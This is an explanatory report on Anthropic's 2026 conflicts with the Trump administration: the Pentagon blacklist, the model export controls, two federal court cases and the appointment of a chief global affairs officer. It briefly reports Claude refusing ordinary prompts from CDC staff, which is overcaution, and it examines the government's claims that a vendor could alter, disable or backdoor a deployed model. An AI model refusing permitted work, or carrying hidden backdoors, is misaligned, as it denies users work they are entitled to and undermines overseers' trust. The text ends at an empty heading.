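# Anthropic's conflicts with the Trump administration and its appointment of a chief global affairs officer in August 2026

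## The appointment and the disputes that preceded it

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, best known for its Claude models. On 4 August 2026 it appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, as its first chief global affairs officer. The appointment followed months of conflict with President Donald Trump's administration, and part of that conflict was by then being litigated in two federal courts.

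Claude, Anthropic's large language model, learns the patterns of language from very large collections of data and produces answers that resemble a person's. With access to tools, it can also carry out tasks, sometimes without step-by-step direction. Judge Rita Lin describes Claude in roughly those terms in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) and notes that US intelligence and defense agencies have used it since 2024. Two of Anthropic's founders, the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, run the company as chief executive and president. Investors valued it at $965 billion in May 2026, according to Kahn's *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026). In November, it sold shares to the public and expected to keep about $117 billion from that offering and a concurrent private sale, according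 to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026).

The new post covers policy, "strategic international engagement" and relations with governments worldwide. Cuéllar reports to Daniela Amodei and works from Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters, a company spokesperson told Reuters, and his job includes the US government as well as the many countries where Anthropic is expanding (Dastin, 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*). He does not report directly to Dario Amodei, who had argued the Pentagon contract himself by email. Anthropic already had a head of policy, Sarah Heck. Its former general counsel has also moved into a role coordinating with foreign governments, according to Law360's *Anthropic Appoints New General Counsel*.

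The company's announcement does not mention Trump, the Pentagon or export controls. In a prepared statement that day, Cuéllar wrote that "democracies must set the terms on which this technology advances". Anthropic declined to make him available to Reuters for an interview.

Cuéllar, who goes by Tino, was born in Matamoros, Mexico, and grew up mostly along the US-Mexico border. *Who is Tino Cuéllar* (Pho, 2026) notes that he attended Calexico High School in California. He then studied at Harvard, Yale Law School and Stanford, where he earned a doctorate in political science. According to his Stanford Law School faculty biography, *Mariano-Florentino (Tino) Cuéllar*, he began his government work at the Treasury under Bill Clinton, led White House teams on justice, public health, immigration and regulatory reform in Barack Obama's first term, and sat on advisory boards for intelligence and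 foreign affairs under Joe Biden. He spent nearly seven years on the California Supreme Court and left in 2021 to become president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a policy research institution, according to At the Lectern's *Former Justice Cuéllar takes new corporate AI position* (2026). He held that job until July 2026 and remains a Stanford professor, on leave.

All three of those presidents were Democrats, and Cuéllar's new job included finding common ground with a Republican administration. He had also worked on one of the subjects in dispute, as co-leader of a California working group on advanced AI. The group's 2025 study informed SB 53, a state law that requires large AI developers to report on their safety standards and on incidents. Anthropic endorsed the bill.

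### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Cuéllar came to the job from Anthropic's system of oversight. The company is a public benefit corporation. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that this legal form lets directors pursue a stated public mission alongside stockholders' financial interests. Anthropic added the Long-Term Benefit Trust to hold it to that mission. The Trust owns a special class of stock, Class T, which has no economic value but lets it elect and remove directors. Anthropic designed this power to grow in stages, based on dates and the amount of money the company had raised, until the Trust could elect a majority of the board.

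Trustees also advise the board and management on AI's risks and benefits. They have no financial stake in Anthropic, and they choose their own successors in consultation with the company. Anthropic (2026) announced Cuéllar's appointment as a trustee on 21 January. At the time, he planned to return to Stanford in July to run a research center and a scholarship program, so the executive post was a change of plan.

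He was therefore a trustee during the public phase of the Pentagon dispute and the export ban in June. He resigned from the trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, to take a job at the company under one of its founders. His seat was still empty in October, when the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs filled a different vacancy.

Accounts differ on how much power the Trust has. Kahn describes it as controlling the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the company's share prospectus that the founders, acting with the employees, can overrule the Trust.

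### The four disputes

The best-known dispute began when the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic make Claude available for "all lawful uses" and Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In June 2026 the Commerce Department issued a directive that temporarily barred Anthropic from offering its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreigners. Anthropic has also long argued for tight limits on selling advanced AI chips to China, while the administration has been more willing to allow such sales. Anthropic supports binding rules for the developers of the most capable models, but the administration has ruled out mandatory licensing and favors federal policy that overrides state AI laws.

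The press uses "blacklist" for the measures that followed the Pentagon dispute in February and March 2026. The main legal measure was a supply chain risk designation, a formal finding that a supplier's products endanger national security systems. The designation lets the Pentagon exclude those products.

Two separate disputes involve exports, one over Anthropic's own models and the other over chips. The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* (2026) summed up the background to the appointment as "Pentagon blacklist and export fights", and the body of the article makes clear that these fights concerned Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Chip export controls govern which processors American companies may sell abroad, and the United States has applied them to advanced AI chips bound for China since 2022. Anthropic uses such chips but does not sell them. It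 objected to the control on its models but wants stronger controls on chips.

Part of the confusion comes from shared legal terms. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers both sets of rules, and both depend on whether a seller needs a license. Under these rules, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the United States also counts as an "export", so the June directive applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

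### Timeline, July 2025 to August 2026

Where an entry names no other source, it rests on Judge Lin's order or on the announcements described above.

- July 2025: The Pentagon awards Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.
- August 2025: Anthropic and the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, announce a deal to supply Claude to all three branches of government. On 27 August Anthropic (2025) introduces an advisory council of former senators and senior security officials.
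- Autumn 2025: The Pentagon tells Anthropic to remove its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses".
- 9 January 2026: Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders equivalent wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services.
- 21 January: Cuéllar joins the Long-Term Benefit Trust.
- 24 February: Hegseth meets Dario Amodei and sets a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. Amodei publicly refuses the terms two days later.
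- 27 February: Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announces the designation and tells military contractors to end their commercial dealings with the company.
- 3 March: The Pentagon formally designates Anthropic under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a defense procurement law (Section 3252).
- 9 March: Anthropic sues in California. It also petitions the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, over a designation under a 2018 procurement law, as Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*, reported. The relevant provision is 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (Section 4713).
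- 26 March: Judge Lin blocks the measures before her while the California case continues.
- 8 April: The D.C. Circuit declines to pause the designation it is reviewing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).
- 17 April: Amodei and senior White House officials discuss working together on Anthropic's new Mythos model.
- May and June: Trump delays an executive order on voluntary reporting of advanced AI releases. The White House then issues a slimmer one that bars mandatory licensing, as Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) recounts.
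- 12 June: Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick places Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls by letter, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic disables both models for all customers.
- 27 June: Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick has cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners".
- 30 June: Lutnick withdraws the controls, in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.
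- 30 July: Judge Lin hears argument on whether to decide the California case without a trial, an occasion that Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, covered live.
- 4 August: Anthropic names Cuéllar chief global affairs officer.

Neither court had issued its main ruling by that date. Judge Lin ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. In September the appeals court upheld the designation it was reviewing, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

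### The kinds of record

Court files are the strongest evidence about the Pentagon dispute, because each side can challenge what the other submits and witnesses make declarations under penalty of perjury. A fact is "undisputed" when the opposing side has not contested it, which is not the same as an independent finding that it is true. The account of the 24 February meeting by Heck, an Anthropic executive, is undisputed in this sense because the government did not contradict it. The "administrative record" is the set of documents that an agency certifies as the basis for its decision. The government's whole rationale came from a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, three days after Trump and Hegseth had announced the measures. The emails in the file are good evidence of what the negotiators wrote to each other. Judge Lin's conclusion that the government meant to punish criticism is a judgment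 about motive, and deserves weight as a reasoned ruling by one court.

A government order is the best evidence of what officials required and when, though it may reveal little about their reasons. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, published on the day of the June order, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. A public statement like this reliably establishes the position a party chose to take, but not whether that position was justified. Some documents are both orders and public statements. Trump's post of 27 February was political rhetoric, but federal agencies also carried it out as an instruction.

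Disclosures are filings that the law requires, such as Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the securities regulator before selling shares. Companies face liability for material falsehoods in such filings, so the facts are usually reliable and the promises cautious. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) found "wiggle room" in the Anthropic filing's commitment to the public good. Lobbying disclosures list spending, subjects and the government bodies that lobbyists contacted, but not what the lobbyists said.

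News reports are often the only account of a private letter or conversation, and their reliability depends on who told the reporter. Several reports may also share one source. The Next Web took its details of Cuéllar's reporting line from Reuters, so its article does not independently confirm them. Reports can also be imprecise. The export controls lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June, but Fortune (2026) rounded this down to two weeks and The Next Web rounded it up to three.

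## What court records show about the Pentagon dispute

### The working relationship before the dispute

The Pentagon had vetted Anthropic at length before it declared the company a security risk. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California described the history in her order of 27 August, mostly from undisputed facts. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency examined Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance to support classified projects. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration gave Claude the highest cloud security certifications for unclassified data. A month later the Pentagon's digital and AI office signed the agreement, worth up to $200 million, to build AI into work across the department.

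From March 2025, the military used Claude Gov, Anthropic's set of models for national security customers, through other contractors' platforms. Anthropic trained Claude Gov to handle classified material, which ordinary Claude may refuse to do. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) states that Claude was reportedly the only frontier model (one of the most capable available) on the Pentagon's classified systems.

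Every Anthropic customer accepts a usage policy, a contract term that lists forbidden uses. The Pentagon's version was looser than the commercial one, and by January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and those bans were in force when the Pentagon granted Anthropic's clearances and signed its agreement with the company. No Pentagon document from before 2 March 2026 identifies Anthropic as a supply chain risk.

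The file contains one complaint about Claude's performance from those years. In 2025, the commercial model refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem. Judge Lin found no sign that the CDC suspected malice or was unhappy with the result, but the government's lawyers later cited the episode as an example of what the Pentagon feared.

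### The two limits

The disagreement began over GenAI.mil, a secure but unclassified network that gives service members access to AI tools. During discussions about putting Claude on the network, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department, its contractors and subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Judge Lin dates this demand to fall 2025, and Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the D.C. Circuit, dates it to September. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* describes these two limits as covering "fully autonomous weapons" and "mass domestic surveillance".

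Anthropic objected to autonomous warfare because it did not think Claude was reliable enough yet. Claude makes mistakes, and in this work an error might kill American troops or civilians. A more reliable model could in principle remove that objection.

Anthropic's main objection to surveillance was that the law permitted too much of it. Amodei wrote to the Pentagon that AI had made possible new kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not had in mind when they wrote the current rules. Software can now sift enormous quantities of information about ordinary people. A promise to use Claude only lawfully could not settle this objection. A more capable model would not help either, because it would also be better at surveillance. Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

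The Pentagon replied that the law already limited what it could do and that a supplier should not add its own limits. Hegseth had said publicly that military AI should operate "without ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on 24 February. He told Anthropic that day that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over it. Hegseth had announced that Grok, the model built into Elon Musk's social network X, would be added to GenAI.mil, and OpenAI said in early February that it would provide a version of ChatGPT for the platform. Those announcements concerned unclassified work, however, and replacing Claude on classified systems was a separate task.

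The limits could be called a veto in the sense that a commander who respected the contract would have had to leave Claude out of some legal operations, and the Pentagon did not want a company's judgment to have that effect. But Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its policy on the Pentagon and could not see how the military used Claude. It could only object that a customer had broken a contract. Amodei told Hegseth that he knew of no operation the restrictions had obstructed.

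### From the first emails to the refusal

Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, negotiated by email from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. They argued about the substance and exchanged draft contract language. On 9 January, Hegseth extended the demand to every Pentagon contract for AI services. The section on responsible AI in his memorandum was headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

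Six days later Amodei sent Michael a detailed explanation of the guardrails he wanted. He wrote that the proposals came "from our understanding of how these particular models behave", and that Anthropic was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. Michael asked Anthropic to trust the Pentagon and its "principle of all lawful use cases". Amodei offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

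Both sides were also arguing in public. In January Amodei published an essay that called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democratic governments, and on 12 February he discussed the subject with The New York Times. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". Michael and Amodei each complained by email about the "noise" in the press, though Judge Lin found that their private exchanges stayed respectful. The difference between the public and private tone became important later, when the government said it had lost trust in the company.

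Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, on 24 February. He brought his deputy, Steve Feinberg, and the department's acquisition chief, top lawyer and chief spokesperson, as well as Michael, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). By Heck's undisputed account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He did not suggest that the models were unsafe or that anyone had compromised them. An anonymous source told the Associated Press, in a report carried by PBS, that the tone was cordial but that Amodei kept to his two limits.

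Hegseth ended by giving Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense requires.

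The two threats are hard to reconcile. A supply chain risk designation is based on a finding that the supplier may sabotage military systems, and it makes little sense to force such a supplier to provide more of its product. Still, the government could reasonably have thought that Claude was valuable and Anthropic's terms unacceptable, and either threat would have put pressure on the company.

Amodei wrote in a public statement on 26 February that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree to the Pentagon's terms. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. But he wrote that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do".

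### Three government actions

Trump posted his order on Truth Social at 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline. Hegseth posted on X a little over an hour later. Anthropic said that evening that neither the Pentagon nor the White House had contacted it directly about the state of the talks. A formal letter dated 3 March reached the company on 4 March. The three measures applied to different people.

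| Measure | Who had to comply | What it forbade |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's post, 27 February | Every federal agency | All use of Anthropic's technology, with six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out |
| Hegseth's post, 27 February | Every contractor, supplier or partner of the US military | Any commercial activity with Anthropic, even if it had nothing to do with the military |
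| Formal designation, 3 March | The Pentagon and companies working on its contracts | Use of Anthropic's products in the Pentagon systems and contracts that Sections 3252 and 4713 cover |

Trump's order reached agencies with no part in national defense. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude at once, and the head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency announced that it was ending all use of Anthropic's products. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub" (subcontractor). The National Nuclear Security Administration sent the company stop-work orders. Trump also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during the phase-out.

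Hegseth's ban on contractors went furthest because it restricted whom private companies could deal with in their own business. Anthropic disclosed in its D.C. Circuit brief that Google and Amazon each own at least a tenth of the company. Both also sell cloud services to the Pentagon, so Hegseth's post, read literally, would have made them choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Several law firms sent alerts suggesting that Pentagon contractors reconsider their relationships with Anthropic.

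At a hearing in March, government lawyer Eric Hamilton said that the post announcing the ban had no legal effect, S&P Global reported. By the summer the government had conceded that no statute gave Hegseth the power to issue such a ban. But he never rescinded it, and the government's lawyers would not agree to a court order blocking it. A contractor who read the post in early March could not have known it was safe to ignore.

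The formal designation was narrower. Anthropic said that it applied only to work on defense contracts, Fortune (2026) reported on 9 March. Hegseth invoked two laws at once. Under Section 3252, he excluded Anthropic from supplying national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, for commanding forces or in weapons. Under Section 4713, he took every exclusionary step the law allows against all the Anthropic products it covers. On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer told Pentagon leaders to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days and to write the ban into current and future contracts. As of September, Anthropic was the only American company to have received such a designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

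Two facts are hard to reconcile with an urgent danger. Hegseth required Anthropic to keep serving the military for up to six months, and the armed forces were reportedly using Claude at the time to help process intelligence and targeting data in the war with Iran. Michael also kept negotiating, and on the morning of 4 March, a day after the designation, he sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

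The government argued that officials who wanted to punish Anthropic for its public statements would not have kept negotiating with it. Judge Lin drew the opposite conclusion from the talks, reasoning that the government might well have made a quiet deal after punishing the company in public. She ruled that the measures were retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

### The Michael memorandum

Michael wrote the 2 March memorandum, a risk assessment of Anthropic, while he was also the Pentagon's negotiator with the company. Department rules assign such assessments to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael later said his office had taken over those for AI after a reorganization. Anthropic did not see the memorandum until 19 March, ten days after it sued.

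Michael argued that Anthropic had grown more dangerous as the negotiation went on. By his account, the company insisted on terms stricter than the law, then asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He wrote that in the final weeks it used the private talks for its own public relations and became "increasingly hostile" in the press, and that its leaders questioned the military's use of Claude during active operations.

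He also warned of technical risks. Anthropic, he argued, might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation if the company thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its lines. Claude might also "drift", or get worse, as Anthropic fed it new data. He said the Pentagon would be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors.

#### The claims the government dropped

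The warning about interference during an operation did not hold up in the lawsuit. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, said in a sworn declaration that the company gives the Pentagon a finished version of Claude, which does not change or degrade on its own. Anthropic cannot access the model, alter it, shut it down or see what users type into it. It also cannot patch the model like ordinary software, so each update requires training a complete replacement, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before it is used in operations. The government offered no evidence to contradict any of this.

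The government's position changed within weeks. In a declaration on 17 March, Michael said it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he filed a second declaration that omitted this claim and discussed only the risk in new versions of Claude. By the summer the government's lawyers were writing that real-time access to a deployed model was "not DoW's true concern".

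The government's remaining technical argument was that Anthropic might tamper with a future version of Claude before delivery by building in a hidden restriction or weakness, which is sometimes called model poisoning. At the July hearing, according to Parloff, James Harlow argued for the Justice Department that the army can take a rifle apart to see whether the maker followed its specifications, but cannot inspect a large AI model in the same way. He has a point, because testers can try only a sample of the situations a model will meet, and a hidden fault may not show up. But this is true of every company's models, and the government accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It therefore needed a reason to distrust Anthropic in particular.

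#### The reasons for distrust

The claim about an "approval role" seems to come from a single conversation. Michael declared on 24 March that, at a 4 December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. Anthropic denies ever saying it wanted a role in approving operations. Both accounts could be honest. The company may have thought it was making its limits more flexible, while Michael heard that an officer in a crisis would need to call a supplier for permission. No other evidence shows Anthropic asking for control over operations beyond the usage policy itself.

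Far less is known about the operation that Anthropic's leaders supposedly questioned. Michael said an unnamed executive had commented to a software vendor that supports military operations. Harlow told the court in July that the executive had asked whether it was right to use Claude in an ongoing operation, and that the question had worried the vendor too. He said the exact words were unsuitable for the public record. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to interfere, and Amodei told the Pentagon before 27 February that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

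The government added more reasons after the case began. It cited the CDC's trouble with refused prompts, and Harlow mentioned doubts about how Anthropic protected classified details. Michael also pointed to a message Amodei sent employees on 27 February, which the news site The Information published. In it, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's new Pentagon deal as "safety theater" and said that much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying was "straight up lies". Nothing indicates that Hegseth knew of the message when he signed the designation, though an official who read it could easily conclude that the relationship had broken down. The government's own index dates the article to 4 March, a day after the designation.

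Without the technical claims the government abandoned, its case rested mainly on Anthropic's refusal to change the contract, one remark about an operation, and the company's statements to the press. These are understandable reasons for a customer to look for another supplier, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic would secretly sabotage its own product.

### The evidence of commercial harm

The Pentagon agreement was worth roughly 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to a Bloomberg figure that Fortune (2026) repeated on 5 March. The larger financial risk was that other customers would leave.

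In the month before Judge Lin blocked the measures, defense contractors reviewed their use of Claude, and many looked for ways to end it. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about being associated with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated in its filings that this switch cost it about $100 million in expected business, according to domain-b's *Anthropic sues to block Pentagon blacklist, warns of multibillion-dollar revenue collapse*. It also described stalled talks with financial institutions worth about $180 million.

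The largest figures are forecasts. Ramasamy estimated that the designation could immediately cost Anthropic more than $150 million in expected annual revenue tied to Pentagon contracts. He had projected almost $500 million in revenue from the whole public sector in 2026. Anthropic also told the court that it could lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients, and that its total 2026 revenue could fall by "multiple billions of dollars". The executives who made these estimates had reason to describe the worst case, because the company was seeking an emergency order, and they assumed that all the measures would stay in force.

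That did not happen, so nobody can check the forecasts against events. The government pointed to reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing. Judge Lin gave this little weight because by then she had blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the Section 3252 designation. But the company grew even though the Section 4713 designation stayed in effect. This suggests that Anthropic could bear losing Pentagon work alone, and that most of the billions in feared losses depended on civilian agencies and private contractors leaving too. The D.C. Circuit took a similar view in April, when it called the threat a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

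Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit in April that Hegseth had canceled the $200 million agreement. At the July hearing, its lawyer Michael Mongan said that most agencies were still working with the company and that two had paused contracts. He knew of no agency that had canceled a contract since Judge Lin's injunction in March. The Pentagon expected to finish phasing out Claude by 30 September.

### What the court file leaves out

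The largest gap in the court record concerns Trump's reasons. The file contains no briefing or memorandum showing what he knew about Anthropic on 27 February. When Judge Lin asked in July how she could tell whether he had seen the Pentagon's material, Harlow answered that she should judge the post on its face. Hegseth's thinking is better documented, but only through his public statements, Heck's account of one meeting and papers his staff completed after he announced the decision.

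Politics may have played a part that nobody put in writing. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on 27 February that David Sacks, Trump's top AI adviser, had accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "fear-mongering" and of trying to bend regulation to its own advantage. The newspaper also quoted Steven Feldstein, who studies the military use of AI at the Carnegie Endowment, which Cuéllar then led. Feldstein called the clash "as much of a political fight as a military use issue". Amodei told his employees that the Pentagon disfavored Anthropic because it had not supported Trump and had backed AI regulation. Trump's phrase "radical left, woke company" fits that explanation, but it does not show whether politics caused the decision or only affected how it was announced.

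The government also declined to tell the court how much it still relied on Claude. Judge Lin asked whether any agency had expanded its use since February, because growing reliance would be hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. The Justice Department objected that the answer would involve confidential information about national security tools. Harlow said he had no authority to answer that day and asked for a week to prepare a written response.

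## Why two courts disagreed about the blacklist

Hegseth used two procurement laws to exclude Anthropic, and Congress had assigned challenges under each law to a different court. A supplier can challenge a Section 3252 designation in an ordinary federal district court, and Anthropic chose the one in San Francisco. Only the D.C. Circuit may hear challenges to a Section 4713 exclusion. On 9 March Anthropic therefore had to file two cases about what was in practice a single decision.

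Congress passed the older law, Section 3252, because it worried that a global technology industry had left the Pentagon open to attack through its suppliers. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as "sabotage or subversion" by foreign intelligence services, terrorists "or other hostile elements". Section 4713 dates from 2018 and gives federal agency heads a similar power over information technology. The comparison below draws on the US District Court for the Northern District of California's August order and the D.C. Circuit's September opinion, listed in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case file.

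| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the risk | An "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | "Any person" may sabotage information technology, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Procedure | Consult officials, find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available, and explain this to Congress | Make the same written findings, but first notify the supplier and let it respond, unless an urgent security interest justifies a delay |
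| Effect | Keeps the supplier out of contracts and subcontracts for the Pentagon's national security systems | Lets an agency bar the supplier from its contracts and from subcontracts on its work |
| Court | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit only, within 60 days of notice |
| Result | Judge Lin struck the designation down on 27 August | A panel of three judges upheld it, 2-1, on 25 September |

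The definitions differ in ways that helped the government in the Washington case. An American supplier that openly refuses a contract term is hard to call an "adversary", but it is certainly a "person". A company that trains its model to refuse some requests could also loosely be said to "manipulate" how the product works. Still, both definitions include sabotage and malicious functions, which suggests that Congress had bad faith in mind each time.

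### The California case

While the case continued, Judge Lin's injunction of 26 March restored the situation that existed before Trump's post. The Pentagon did not have to use Claude and could still change suppliers by lawful means.

The government appealed on 2 April to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, but did not ask for an emergency stay. The Ninth Circuit later paused the appeal at both sides' request. The government had argued that the D.C. Circuit's decision might narrow the issues or make the appeal unnecessary, according to MLex's *US appeal of loss to Anthropic stayed by US Ninth Circuit* (2026).

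By the hearing on 30 July, both sides had asked for summary judgment, which a judge can grant without a trial when the key facts are undisputed. Judge Lin asked the government's lawyer whether canceling a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. He would not answer yes or no, but he conceded that the government's extra freedom in dealing with its own contractors does not cover measures outside those contracts. That hurt his case, because Hegseth's ban also covered companies' private business.

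#### Retaliation for speech

Four weeks later, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. To win its free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that the First Amendment protected its statements, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the statements were a substantial reason for the response. The government did not dispute the deterrent effect, but argued that the case involved no speech, only a contract negotiation. Judge Lin answered that Anthropic had been debating the proper limits on the government's use of AI, a matter of public concern even though it came up in bargaining.

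Judge Lin based her finding about the motive mainly on the government's own statements. Hegseth's post accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and the Michael memorandum listed the company's press statements among the reasons for its rising risk level. Trump and Hegseth acted the day after Amodei published his refusal, and both accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military. Lin read the accusation as a complaint about public pressure, since the private talks had been polite.

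That reading is open to question because Hegseth also complained about Anthropic's terms of service and said the company wanted "veto power" over operations. He could have meant that refusing to sell without conditions was a strong-arm tactic. The posts contain evidence for both motives, so a lot depended on what the government had to prove next.

Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial reason for the measures, the government had to show that it would have taken them even if the company had refused quietly. This was difficult because the government's lawyers said Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract allowed. Judge Lin concluded that Anthropic could not have escaped the measures by accepting the Pentagon's terms on 27 February. She also noted that the usage limits had been in place for two years without causing distrust.

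Courts use a more forgiving test when the government acts as an employer or a customer, because it needs some control over the people who work for it. Judge Lin held that this test did not apply, because the government was making a public example of Anthropic to influence other companies. She applied it anyway and reached the same result, reasoning that a fear that Claude might contain hidden faults could not justify banning it from agencies with no security role. She also distinguished a 2026 case in which the Ninth Circuit had rejected a retaliation claim by a federal employees' union. The hostile remarks in that case appeared in talking points that accompanied an executive order, whereas Trump and Hegseth had put theirs in the orders themselves.

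#### Notice and a chance to reply

The Fifth Amendment's due process clause generally requires the government to hear from a person before it takes away something the law protects. Damage to reputation alone does not trigger this requirement, but Anthropic had also lost its right to compete for federal work. Judge Lin found no emergency that justified acting before hearing from Anthropic. Advance notice could also have made a difference, because the memorandum was based on a mistaken belief that Anthropic could interfere with Claude after delivery.

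Judge Lin relied heavily on a decision that the D.C. Circuit had issued nine days earlier. Hesai, a Chinese technology company, had challenged the Pentagon's decision to list it as a "Chinese military company". The appeals court held that, unless the Pentagon had a specific need to act urgently, it had to notify Hesai, disclose its unclassified evidence and let the company respond before listing it. Judge Lin saw no principled reason to give Anthropic fewer protections.

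#### The definition and the Pentagon's reasons

Michael had written that Anthropic wanted an "operational veto" and that this met the legal definition of a supply chain risk. Judge Lin held that Section 3252 covers covert acts, and that a supplier stating its terms in public is doing the opposite. She wrote that the designation failed even under "maximum deference" because the government had offered no specific reason to expect secret sabotage.

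The government's best practical argument was that even if the Pentagon stopped buying Claude through ordinary procurement, other companies might still build it into products they sold to the military. Judge Lin replied that the memorandum had not given this as a reason and that existing rules seemed to deal with it. One rule she cited restricts subcontracts with companies that the government has barred, but it exempts off-the-shelf commercial products, which might include Claude. So the problem was probably more serious than she acknowledged, although the Pentagon had not relied on it in March.

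Judge Lin also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. He declared that no milder measure was available, but nothing in the file showed that anyone had considered one. He sent six identical notices to congressional committees without the explanation the law requires. The risk assessment came from the wrong under secretary. The government called these errors harmless. Legally, an error is harmless only if it clearly made no difference, and Judge Lin would not assume that, though it is difficult to imagine Hegseth changing his mind after announcing that his decision was final.

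Anthropic's other main argument was that the designation was "arbitrary and capricious". Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging federal agencies, a court can set aside a decision that lacks a reasoned explanation. Judge Lin concluded that the explanation for the designation was probably a pretext. Michael finished his memorandum one business day after Hegseth announced the decision. Every other document supporting the designation dated from 2 or 3 March or from the lawsuit, except a contractor's background report of 26 February, which did not identify the risks that Hegseth later cited. Judge Lin compared the case with the Supreme Court's 2019 decision on the census, in which the justices rejected the government's explanation because it did not match the record.

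She also gave weight to what the government did later. According to news reports she cited, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Anthropic's Mythos model in the spring. The government offered no evidence to explain why it would work on sensitive projects with a company it considered a potential saboteur.

#### What Anthropic lost

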